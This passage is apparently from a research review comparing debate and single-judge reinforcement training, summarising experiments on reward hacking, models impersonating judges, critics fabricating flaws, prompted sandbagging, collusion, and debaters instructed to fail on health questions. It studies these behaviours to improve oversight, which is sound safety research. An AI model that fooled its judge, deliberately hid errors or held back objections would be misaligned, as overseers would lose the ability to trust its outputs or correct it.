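Different models may still be more useful as a source of demonstrations than as permanent opponents. A separate critic could be as unhelpful overall as those in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs and still raise one objection that the trained critic has been avoiding. That one example would be enough for the developers to begin training on.

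## Direct comparisons of single-judge and debate training

Developers can add demonstrations to either kind of training, so they still have to choose between a single judge and a debate. Several groups compared the two in 2026, but they mostly studied whether models learn to fool the judge, which is a different problem from holding back. The closest any of them came to studying deliberate holding back was a Google DeepMind experiment in which prompts told the models to mislead the judge.

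### Peak accuracy

Kenton and colleagues published the most thorough comparison in August 2026, and their main result concerns reward hacking. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on mathematics problems against a weaker judge, which received the proposer's answer alone, the answer with a critique, or the answer with a critique and a rebuttal.

Half of the problems were for training and half for validation. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

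None of the three arrangements used the reference answers for training. A separate run did, rewarding the policy whenever its final answer matched. This gives a rough idea of how well the policy could do if the judge never made a mistake.

| Training | Runs | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate (answer and critique) | 4 | 74.7% |
| Checked answers | 1 | 77.3% |

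Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the single judge and checked answers. With one more decimal place, the calculation is

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45$$

So the 45% corresponds to a gain of about two percentage points and is quite uncertain. The lower end of the 95% interval for debate is 73.7%, which would make the recovered share 23%. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that, for the same reason, their 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak is overconfident.

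A peak in accuracy is also only useful if developers can find it. Kenton and colleagues found theirs using the answer key, which developers wouldn't have for the tasks where they most need debate. With a single judge, accuracy fell after the peak, so training for too long produced a worse model, whereas with debate it levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the higher peak, and that seems right.

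### How the judge's reliability changed

To measure reward hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the answer key. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here the judge accepts $a$ correct solutions and $b$ wrong ones, and rejects $c$ correct solutions and $d$ wrong ones.

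In the following invented example, the policy gets 700 of 1,000 problems right both before and after it learns to fool the judge.

| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 650 of 700 | 100 of 300 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| After | 690 of 700 | 240 of 300 | 0.93 | 0.33 |

The reward has risen a lot even though the policy is no better at mathematics. MCC also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject correct solutions, so it can detect exploitation by either side.

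With a single judge, MCC fell steadily. The proposer learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or an approving critic into its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

One of these solutions was to a problem about a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile while the boss keeps adding more. There are nine letters, the secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer answered 128 because it assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch. It then made up remarks in which the critic and judge approved of its logic, and the real judge accepted the answer. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter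 9 before lunch, or may not receive it until after typing some of the others.

With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer. The proposer still took shortcuts, but it didn't learn to impersonate anyone. Kenton and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a weakened judge, which couldn't reason privately and had to respond in under fifty words.

| What the judge sees | MCC with the standard judge | MCC with the weakened judge |
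|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | Fell steadily | Least stable |
| Answer and critique | Stable for much longer | More stable than with the answer alone, but much less than with the standard judge |
| Answer, critique and rebuttal | No better than without the rebuttal, in preliminary runs | Most stable, declining about as slowly as with the standard judge and a critique, but from a lower start |

With the rebuttal, the policy trained against the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the policy trained with a critique and the standard judge.

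Some of debate's apparent stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep the two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. A proposer that changes more slowly should take longer to learn to fool the judge. A single-judge run at the same reduced rate would help separate this effect from the critic's effect. Slower training doesn't obviously explain debate's higher peak, though, or why the impersonation never appeared.

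Kenton and colleagues also trained on only a fifth of the problems. This hurt performance on new problems much more when the policy trained on checked answers than when it trained against the judge. They conclude that tricks for persuading a judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. That makes sense, because impersonating the judge works on any problem. A withheld argument may matter to only a few questions, so the model could learn to use a trick on every problem long before training elicits the argument.

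### Prompts that told the models to mislead the judge

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues gave the models instructions that worked against the training. They told the proposer to solve the problem correctly in its private reasoning, then write a convincing solution with one subtle error, such as a wrong sign, that changed the final answer. This is close to sandbagging, because the proposer has to work out the right answer and then hide it from the judge.

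The critic was told to steer the judge towards the wrong verdict. It was supposed to defend wrong solutions, dismissing any real errors, and to invent a fatal flaw in correct ones. Telling the critic to defend wrong solutions amounts to telling it to withhold its valid objections.

Kenton and colleagues trained the misleading proposer either with no critic or with a critic that had its ordinary prompt, and they ran each setup with both the standard and the weakened judge. With the weakened judge, they also ran a debate in which both sides had misleading prompts.

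At first the proposer followed its prompts, and its accuracy was much lower than usual. It hid this poorly. Some solutions jumped to an answer that didn't follow from the working, and sometimes the proposer openly wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. Training then largely overrode the prompts.

| Arrangement | Peak accuracy | Judge's reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading proposer, no critic | Similar to ordinary single-judge training | Fell as the proposer learned to exploit the judge |
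| Misleading proposer, ordinary critic | Similar to ordinary debate, and higher than without a critic | Held up better |
| Misleading proposer and critic, weakened judge | Roughly the same as ordinary debate | Worse than in ordinary debate |

The proposer stopped deliberately giving wrong answers even without a critic. With the weakened judge and no critic, this took about 20% of the training steps, and the proposer then began exploiting the judge. Debate helped mostly because the judge was harder to fool, an advantage it also had in the main experiment.

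The debate with two misleading prompts is the closest these experiments come to a test of collusion. When the proposer gave a wrong answer, both models had instructions to make the judge accept it. The critic would lose reward by doing so, which gave it a reason to disobey. But the critic also had instructions to invent flaws in correct solutions, and these matched its reward, since a critic gains whenever the judge rejects a solution. Throughout training, the critic kept fabricating errors and the judge kept believing them, although the proposer's accuracy improved.

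These results are encouraging, but the models were probably much easier to correct than a model with its own reasons for holding back. Kenton and colleagues call prompted misalignment a relatively mild stress test and leave learned misbehaviour to future work. They suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than following the prompt. That explanation requires the proposer to give some correct answers early on for training to reinforce, and a policy that held back more reliably might not give any.

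The reward also depended only on the final answer. A proposer that reached the right number would get the full reward whatever else it left out, so we can't tell from this experiment whether debate leads a proposer to give arguments it would otherwise omit.

In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues add that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win. They say models that were already somewhat misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They plan to begin debate training before the models become misaligned, and to train them in a way that discourages collusion.

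### What the word limit costs

Kenton and colleagues had to restrict the critic to get these results. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards long responses. The proposer's accuracy also collapsed. They think training with debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

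They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques and rebuttals, with a penalty proportional to the excess. The private reasoning had no length limit. Accuracy was similar at all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, bolded more of its text, and occasionally dominated the debate.

Such a short critique can be enough in competition mathematics, where one wrong step may invalidate a solution. In one debate, the proposer calculated the minimum of an expression from a boundary value that no permitted numbers could reach. The critic explained the error in a short paragraph, and the judge correctly rejected the solution.

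An objection to a clinical trial or a large program might take several pages. A critic limited to 100 words would have to leave most of it out, and the developers would struggle to tell whether the critic had run out of room or was holding back. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the word limit may prevent substantive critiques and cause the judge to miss subtle flaws.

Developers who keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment can tolerate a poor critic, even one that lies during training, as long as the proposer improves. Developers who want to hear the critic's best objection have more reason to worry about what the limit leaves out.

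### Critics that learned to denounce everything

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also compared a single judge, debate and checked answers on mathematics problems at about the same time. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critics learned to fool the judge with spurious criticisms.

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B debaters, with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposer's accuracy rose under every method, and debate ranked between the single judge and checked answers, as they had expected. But in four-turn debates, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

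The critic had learned to use strong, emotive language to call every solution inadequate. In the four-turn debates, it first agreed that the solution appeared correct, then denounced it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same happened more slowly when the judge was as capable as the debaters. These results come from a single random seed, so we can't conclude much from the exact curves.

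The proposer was able to improve while the judge got worse because the training compared the proposer's answers to the same problem with one another. If the judge accepts 15% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution still earns 0.10 more on average, the same advantage as with acceptance rates of 90% and 80%. The training can therefore push the proposer toward correct solutions even when the critic wins most debates.

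This gives less reason to expect that rewards will draw out a withheld objection. If a critic already wins 95% of its debates by denouncing everything, adding the true objection could raise its win rate by at most 5 percentage points.

Several differences might explain why the critic did so much more damage to the judge's verdicts here than at DeepMind.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
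|---|---|---|
| Problems | Competition-style, with the policy starting just below the judge's 67% | An easier benchmark that the policy had largely mastered |
| Debaters' reasoning | Hidden, with no artificial cut | Limited to 768 tokens |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reasoning at length | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Length of a critique | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens, or very roughly 550 words |
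| Who speaks last | The critic, or the proposer if there is a rebuttal | The critic |

The difficulty of the problems affects how often an honest critic can win. If the judge is always right, the critic wins only when the solution is wrong. At the 74.7% peak accuracy in the DeepMind experiment, that would be about 25% of debates. If the proposer were right 95% of the time, an honest critic could win only 5% and would have to bluff to win any others. Bluffing therefore becomes relatively more attractive as the proposer improves, even if debate is working well.

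Kenton and colleagues think Wells and colleagues cut the debaters' reasoning short because the problems were too easy for the debaters. Shorter reasoning leaves more wrong answers to criticise, but it also gives the critic less opportunity to find the errors in them.

The judge probably matters too. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, their critics also began bluffing. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models without an opponent and found that they fooled judges less deeply when the judges had been better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training. Wang found no clear evidence that the gap in ability between policy and judge determined how quickly judges were hacked, but the twelve policy-judge combinations were too few to formally separate the two explanations. A developer choosing a judge should therefore test how well it tells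 right answers from wrong ones, as well as how much less capable it is than the policy.

### Judges that check and judges that defer

Other researchers have compared the judge's verdicts with and without a debate, but they didn't train the debaters. Their comparisons can help explain when a critic is useful, but they can't show what a policy would learn from those verdicts.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested eight combinations of task and models. Their critic could agree with the proposer, so it didn't have to attack correct solutions. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. The two columns of scores below correspond most closely to the first two arrangements in the DeepMind experiment.

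| Task | Debater and judge | Answer alone | Answer and critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.846 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 |
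| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 |

A critique raised the score substantially in four of the eight cases. Elasky and colleagues count five successes because they compare debate with consultancy, in which the proposer also argues for its answer. The extra case is gpt-oss on mathematics, where consultancy made the judge worse and debate only returned it to about its level with the answer alone. The comparison in the table is more relevant to the choice between debate and a plain single judge.

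The debate researcher Julian Michael objected in the comments that this score can favour debate simply because consultancy makes judges agree too often. With Claude Opus on the logic puzzles, for example, a judge that always agreed would be right 60.8% of the time but score only 0.378. Elasky and colleagues replied with ordinary accuracy figures, in which debate beat consultancy by between 2.5 and 10.9 percentage points in their five successful cases. These figures are good evidence of a real effect, though in some cases it is much smaller than in the original scores.

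Their explanation, also given in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, is that the critic must classify answers better than the judge does and the judge must check the critic's claims. Among the correct verdicts reviewed in that paper, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67% of cases when it saw only the answer, but in 16% when it also saw a critique. The judges that benefited from debate still checked in at least 97% of cases with a critique.

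The DeepMind experiment by Kenton and colleagues seems to fit both conditions. Its policy could learn to classify solutions well when trained on the answer key, and its standard judge worked through the solution and the critique step by step. The weakened judge could check very little, and the critic swayed it easily.

A critic that holds back objections could do a lot of harm to a judge that relies on it. In one set of results, the recall of the Qwen3.5-35B judge, roughly the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues think that the judges were often accepting the critic's view without checking it, despite instructions to verify the solution themselves. Critics make more mistakes on hard problems, so some of the drop would have happened even if the judges had not relied on the critic. But a critic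 that deliberately approved a flawed answer might mislead these judges in much the same way as one that missed the flaw.

Debates in which each side must defend an assigned answer have also given mixed results with model judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

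Among the model judges without implanted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance, and the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Persuasive arguments for a false answer can evidently make a weak judge less accurate than having no argument. Having the judges debate each other isn't an obvious remedy, since *SLMJury* found that no group of small models that debated this way was better than its strongest member at marking answers right or wrong.

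### Whether the critic needs training

If an ordinary, untrained critic were good enough, developers could use a separate model that doesn't share the proposer's secrets. The research group Arcadia Alignment published some evidence for this in 2026. It imitated debate training without changing any weights, by sampling many answers and selecting the ones that did best with the judge.

For each question, the researchers sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker Qwen model scored the exchanges. The researchers could then select more strongly for winning solutions, for damaging critiques, or for both.

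On programming questions, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest made the proposer win more often but lowered its accuracy. Adding one ordinary critique removed this problem. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference to accuracy on programming, logic puzzles or formal proofs. Rebuttals helped on the first two but hurt on formal proofs.

In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics with fixed weights did no better than a single judge, which led them to a different conclusion. The two results may be compatible. Over a long training run, a proposer can gradually learn to write solutions that get past a critic that never changes. Arcadia Alignment's method only selects among solutions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 already writes, so the proposer can't learn to do this. Arcadia's main test also used only 28 questions, and the researchers say they can't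 rule out a small benefit from improving the critic.

The same method is unlikely to find an argument that a model almost never gives, because all 50 critiques may leave it out.

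## Experiments with debaters made to hold back on one subject

The DeepMind experiment prompted the models to mislead the judge on every question. A model with something to hide would more plausibly hold back on one subject and work normally on the rest. Brown and colleagues tested that case in two experiments. In one, they took a critic that had learned to accept false health claims and trained it under judges of varying reliability. In the other, they instructed two debaters throughout training to give wrong answers on health questions.

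### A critic that accepts false health claims

The critic experiment is a one-round debate in which only the critic is trained. The questions come from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. The proposer answers a random half truthfully and lies on the rest. The critic then agrees or disagrees.

The critic was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with downloadable weights. Before the reinforcement learning, Brown and colleagues fine-tuned it to go along with the proposer on health questions while staying critical on other subjects. They used only questions that the critic had answered correctly on its own. When it accepted a false answer, it could therefore usually have given the right one, though a single correct answer to a multiple-choice question can be a lucky guess. This makes the critic a fair stand-in for a debater that could point out a flaw but doesn't.

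The judges differed only in $c$, the probability that they penalised the critic for accepting a lie about health.

| Proposer | Critic | Reward on health questions | Reward on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Agrees | 1 | 1 |
| Truthful | Disagrees | 0 | 0 |
| Lying | Disagrees | 1 | 1 |
| Lying | Agrees | 0 with probability $c$, otherwise 1 | 0 |

The experiment used four judges, with $c$ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. Under all four, the best policy is to give the right verdict, which always earns 1. Accepting a health lie earns $1-c$ on average, and disagreeing with everything earns nothing whenever the proposer is truthful.

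Brown and colleagues trained the debaters with NGRPO, a variant of GRPO that penalises a group of attempts even when all of them fail. Standard GRPO does not, so with it the habit of holding back could have survived for a reason unrelated to the judge.

They measured the share of lies the critic caught on health questions that it hadn't trained on.

| Critic | Share of health lies caught |
|---|---|
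| Original model | 0.56 |
| After fine-tuning to defer on health | 0.08 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning with a perfect judge | 0.74 and still rising |
| Control: original model after the same reinforcement learning | About 0.9 |

Even the original model accepted 44% of the lies, although it could answer the questions by itself. A critic that seems to be holding back may therefore sometimes just be deferring.

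Training with a perfect judge slowly undid the fine-tuning. The last three measurements, taken 638 steps apart, were 0.58, 0.64 and 0.74, and the run ended after 6,380 steps. At that pace, the critic would have needed about 1,300 more steps to catch up with the control, which had levelled off long before. The pace is uncertain because these measurements used only about 54 questions; the 95% interval for 0.74 is roughly 0.61 to 0.84.

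The slow recovery is a little surprising, because a critic that catches 8% of lies has about an even chance of catching one at least once in eight attempts, which gave training many successful objections to reinforce. But 8% is an average, and there could be particular questions on which the critic almost never objected.

### Weaker judges and noisier judges

The critic finished further behind its control when the judge was weaker. The reason is less clear, because lowering $c$ both reduces the average penalty for accepting a lie and makes that penalty depend on chance.

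| Judge strength $c$ | Average penalty for accepting a lie | Variance of the reward, $c(1-c)$ | Push against accepting lies, relative to a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The last column is an illustrative calculation for NGRPO with groups of eight, when all eight attempts accept the lie.

The variance is largest at $c = 0.5$. If the amount of noise were all that mattered, the judge with $c = 0.1$ should have done less damage than the one with $c = 0.5$, but it did more. Brown and colleagues read their results as consistent with the weaker penalty causing most of the damage, but they acknowledge that the experiment doesn't establish this. One reason is that the noise also grows relative to the average penalty as $c$ falls. The standard deviation of the reward equals the average penalty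 at $c = 0.5$ and is three times as large at $c = 0.1$. Both explanations therefore predict that weaker judges do worse.

They suggest separating the two with a judge that gives a reward of exactly $1-c$ whenever it accepts a lie, but they didn't run this test. It would also need a different training algorithm, because NGRPO, like GRPO, normally removes the scale of the rewards. A guaranteed penalty of 0.1 would therefore produce the same updates as a guaranteed penalty of 1. If their version also removed the scale, the small average penalty can't have slowed recovery by itself, and the cause must have been the lies that were accepted without any penalty.

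Their follow-up work, still in progress, is consistent with this interpretation. It uses a deterministic evaluator that never penalises a fixed set of inputs, and recovery is also slower with that evaluator.

Theory gives an idea of how much delay to expect from random errors. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO with an unreliable judge by the equation

$$\dot{p} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma(p)} \, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

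where $p$ is the share of wrong answers, $\dot{p}$ is how fast it changes, $\eta$ sets the speed of learning and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. $J$ is the rate at which the judge rewards right answers minus the rate at which it rewards wrong ones. For the health lies this is $1 - (1-c)$, which is just $c$.

As long as $J$ is above zero, wrong answers eventually disappear, so a weak judge slows training but doesn't change where it ends. In the critic's case, the equation implies that the climb from 8% to 74% takes about six times as many steps with $c = 0.1$ as with a perfect judge. This is only a rough guide, because the equation describes ordinary GRPO on a single prompt. Training also needs some right answers to start from, because if $p$ is exactly 1, it stays at 1.

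Developers train models for a limited number of steps. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and found that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. A critic that would have recovered after 40,000 steps is still holding back if training stops after 6,380.

Brown and colleagues also trained the critic against two language-model judges, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.3 70B. Both judges did slightly worse than an artificial judge that caught the same share of health lies. One possible reason, which they didn't test, is that a language model tends to miss the same lies every time. The critic would then have a stable set of questions on which silence is always safe, and $J$ on those questions would be zero. The survey by Gupta and Joshi offers some indirect support. It cites a finding that nine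 leading judges together were worth only about two independent votes, suggesting that judges find the same things hard.

Consistent errors are also the ones a policy learns to exploit. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker wrongly passed answers that contained a particular trigger. When the trigger always worked, accuracy collapsed. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models stopped exploiting the error and learned almost normally. Brown's critic, unlike these models, started with the bad habit and didn't have to discover it. Still, it seems worse for a judge to always miss one particular lie than to have a 50% chance of missing any lie.

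### Debaters with instructions to fail on health questions

The critic experiment trains only one model, so it can't show what happens when both debaters hold back. To study that case, Brown and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B by self-play on MMLU questions.

The researchers first fine-tuned the policy to answer wrongly on every subject, which lowered its accuracy to about the level of guessing. This left room for reinforcement learning to improve accuracy on every subject. Throughout the reinforcement learning, they prompted both debaters to answer A on every health question and to answer normally on everything else. In some runs this was a plain instruction, and in others it was part of playing a secretly misaligned AI.

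Comparing the two sets of questions helps distinguish a problem with the training from holding back. If accuracy had stayed low on both, the training itself would have been at fault. If it recovered on the other subjects but not on health, that would look like successful holding back.

The judge was either an answer key or a Qwen3 model of one of several sizes. The debates varied in length, down to zero rounds. With zero rounds, the proposer gave an answer and the judge scored it. This is the closest the experiment comes to single-judge training, and it used the same policy, questions and instructions as the longer debates.

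Accuracy on the other subjects recovered towards the level of the model before its fine-tuning, while health accuracy generally rose much more slowly. Extra rounds of debate slowed recovery slightly on the other subjects and more on health. Each result is an average of eight runs, so it is unlikely to be due to one unusual run.

At face value, this is evidence that debate is more vulnerable to holding back than single-judge training. The debaters appeared to resist training on the subject they were told to protect, and giving them more time to argue made the resistance worse.

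The researchers scored the proposer on its final answer, after the whole exchange. A proposer that started with the right answer could abandon it after several more turns of thinking about the instruction. Some of the effect of length could therefore come from what happens within a long debate, even if training had improved the proposer's opening answer just as much.

### Looking for the cause

One early explanation was that the debaters were colluding. Each extra turn gives them another chance to settle on answer A together, and perhaps to turn the judge against whichever of them didn't commit to it first. If this were happening, they should have agreed with each other more on health questions than on other subjects, but they agreed less. Measuring agreement is a good test here because colluding meant converging on a known answer. It would be a poor test for critics that collude by leaving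 out an objection, since they could still disagree about everything else.

Another possible cause was the single reward at the end of a long exchange. This could explain why extra rounds slowed recovery on the ordinary subjects, but Brown and colleagues doubted that it could explain why the effect was so much worse on health.

They then worked through the five stages by which training removes a behaviour. Brown and colleagues describe the diagnosis in their companion post:

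- Training included plenty of health questions.
- The debaters held back badly, and often gave away why they had chosen a wrong answer.
- The judge noticed. A language model that knew nothing about the instruction labelled features of many transcripts, and the labels showed that giving away the reason went with lower reward. Choosing A went with lower reward more strongly than choosing another wrong answer did.
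- The policy changed in response. The debaters followed the instruction less and less as training went on.

Every step up to the policy update was working, but the instruction still slowed the improvement. The choice of judge made little difference. The remaining step was generalisation from the training questions to other questions.

To test this, they changed the mix of questions. If training on one set no longer improved accuracy on the other, health accuracy should depend on how many health questions the policy trained on. They also repeated everything without the instruction to hold back.

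| Health questions in training | With the instruction | Without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| About 14% | Health recovers much more slowly than other subjects | Both recover quickly |
| 50% | Both recover at the same, fairly slow rate | Both recover quickly |
| None | Health barely improves | Both recover quickly |

When the training questions were evenly mixed, the debaters recovered on health as fast as on any other subject, even though they were still instructed to fail on it. Without that instruction, the mix made no difference, and a policy that never saw a health question in training improved on health almost as much as on other subjects.

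So the debaters hadn't found an effective way to resist training. The instruction had separated health, a small part of the curriculum, from the rest. Brown and colleagues named this effect generalisation splitting.

If the split were complete, the policy would improve on health questions only by training on health questions. At 14%, a run of 256 steps includes about 4,600 health debates. An even mix has 64 per step, so the policy reaches the same number after about 72 steps. With a complete split, health accuracy at the end of the 14% run should therefore match health accuracy at step 72 of the even-mix run. Comparing the two would show how complete the split was.

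Splitting would matter much more if the protected subject were narrower. If only one question in 1,000 were on that subject, a run of this size would include about 33 debates on it. It would take about 140 such runs to give the subject as much training as health got in this one.

### How an instruction can split learning

The debater begins every health question by reasoning about its instruction, and Brown and colleagues attribute the split to this reasoning. An odd opening alone is not enough to cause the split.

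The researchers also had the debaters write a haiku before answering health questions, and improvement carried over as usual. They suspect that early reasoning affects this only if it bears on the answer, as a plan to fail does, but they don't yet have a precise account.

Part of this result may have a simpler explanation. The prompt told the debaters to answer normally on other subjects, so they obeyed it when they answered correctly there. Rewarding thousands of such answers gives a model no reason to disobey the prompt on health, and only the health questions could teach it to do so. The haiku result also fits this explanation, because writing a haiku never conflicts with answering correctly.

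Training with the instruction and then removing it for the final test could distinguish the two explanations. Health accuracy would rise to the level of the other subjects if the skill had carried over and the instruction was hiding it, but would stay low if the skill had not carried over. Brown and colleagues raise a related possibility in a footnote but haven't explored it.

The closest earlier case the researchers know of is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which a model with a hidden trigger kept its bad behaviour through safety training that never included the trigger. In the debate experiment, the separation runs in both directions, and a prompt is enough to create it.

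Neither explanation requires an opponent, but Brown and colleagues suggest that longer debates widen the split because transcripts on the two kinds of question grow more different as they go on. This is plausible, but the runs that varied the mix don't test it, since their published results average over two debate lengths.

### How far the results reach

The experiments used small models answering multiple-choice questions, whereas debate is meant for capable models on questions that nobody can easily check. The researchers also produced the bad behaviour themselves, by fine-tuning in one experiment and by prompting in the other.

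Brown and colleagues also didn't test any realistic countermeasure. Changing the mix to 50% worked well, but only because they knew which subject to add. Jang and colleagues tested countermeasures on similar models without a debate opponent and got more encouraging results. For example, the models recovered quickly when trained on good examples. Those methods might work just as well on Brown and colleagues' debaters.

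Brown and colleagues give weak judges and late rewards as their main reasons for worrying about debate, but neither explains much of what happened in their full debates. The best evidence against debate is still the comparison with zero rounds, and it's hard to say how much of that effect comes from having an opponent rather than from a longer text.

### Why the DeepMind models recovered

Kenton and colleagues also told debaters to get things wrong, and training largely overrode the instruction. The two experiments differ in many ways.

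| | Brown and colleagues, self-play experiment | Kenton and colleagues, misleading prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen3-30B-A3B, with training limited to a small set of added weights | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class, with training of all weights |
| Starting point | Fine-tuned to answer wrongly on every subject | No such fine-tuning |
| Judge | Answer key, or a Qwen3 model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, average of eight votes |
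| Task | Multiple-choice exam questions | Competition-style mathematics |
| Instruction | Always answer A | Solve the problem, then hide one subtle error |
| Share of questions covered | About 14% | All |
| How training compares rewards | Against a running average for each role | Among several versions of the same turn |
| Accuracy measured on | The proposer's final answer | The proposer's first solution |

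The results conflict less than they seem to. In both experiments, training overcame the instruction without help from an opponent. The misleading DeepMind proposer reached its usual peak accuracy with no critic, and Brown's proposer recovered fastest when it answered alone. In the DeepMind experiment, the critic mainly kept the judge from being fooled, which isn't necessary when the judge has an answer key.

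The difference between the slow recovery on health and the complete recovery at DeepMind is still unexplained. The judge is unlikely to be the cause. Averaging eight votes gives finer rewards, which should help, but swapping judges made little difference in Brown's debates, even though one of the judges was an answer key. Fine-tuning the model to answer wrongly doesn't seem to explain the difference by itself either, because the same model recovered quickly on every subject when it wasn't given the instruction.

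The best explanation on present evidence is the share of questions the instruction covers. When it covers every question, the model disobeys it each time it earns a reward for a correct answer, so all of training works against the instruction. When it covers 14% of questions, most of training rewards the model for doing what it was told.

By a rough calculation, this could be enough. With the weakened judge and no critic, the DeepMind proposer needed about 20% of the training steps to start ignoring its prompt. If the prompt had covered only 14% of the problems, and the proposer had learned from those alone, learning to ignore it would have taken $0.20/0.14$, or about 1.4 times the length of the entire run. Kenton and colleagues might have stopped training before the proposer recovered on those problems, and reported a result much like Brown's.

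The kind of instruction may also matter. The DeepMind prompt required the proposer to work out the right answer before hiding it. "Always answer A" requires no such work, and a rule like that survived training better in the experiments by Jang and colleagues. But Brown's debaters followed their rule less and less as training went on, so how easy a rule is to follow can't fully explain whether it survives training.

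The effects of the model and the training method are harder to assess because neither experiment varied them. The DeepMind policy was more capable, training could change all of its weights, and the training method directly compared alternative versions of one turn. Any of these differences could speed up recovery.

The findings on debate length appear to conflict partly because the experiments measured results at different points. In DeepMind's experiment, the rebuttal came after the solution that counted, so it could affect that solution only through the reward. In Brown's debates, every extra round could change the answer that the researchers scored. DeepMind's rebuttal also helped against reward hacking, which is a different problem from holding back.

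### An experiment that could decide

The easiest test would extend the instruction in Brown's set-up to every subject and change nothing else. If the debaters then recovered quickly, the share of questions the instruction covers would explain most of the difference. If they still recovered slowly, the cause would have to be the model, the rule they were following or the training method.

The reverse test would use the DeepMind set-up. Competition mathematics divides naturally into subjects, so the researchers could tell the proposer to hide an error only in geometry problems, and make geometry 14% of the total. They would run this with and without a critic, then repeat both versions with the instruction applied to all problems. Further runs could replace the subtle error with a simple rule, such as always answering 1.

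Comparing debate and single-judge training by the number of training steps would be misleading, because debate training spends about half of each batch on the critic. It would be better to plot geometry accuracy against the number of geometry solutions for which the proposer has been rewarded or penalised. The learning rate would also have to be the same with and without a critic, which it was not in the original DeepMind runs, and the researchers should score only the proposer's first solution.

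| What the researchers might see in geometry | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Slow recovery per step when the instruction covers only geometry, but normal recovery per geometry solution | The share of questions covered explains the difference |
| Fast recovery per step whether the instruction covers geometry or everything | The DeepMind model or training method is better at overriding instructions |
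| Slower recovery with the simple rule than with the subtle error | Strategies that need no reasoning are harder to train away |
| Slower recovery per geometry solution with a critic than without one | Debate itself makes holding back more persistent |
| Faster recovery per geometry solution with a critic than without one | An opponent makes holding back costly, as supporters of debate expect |

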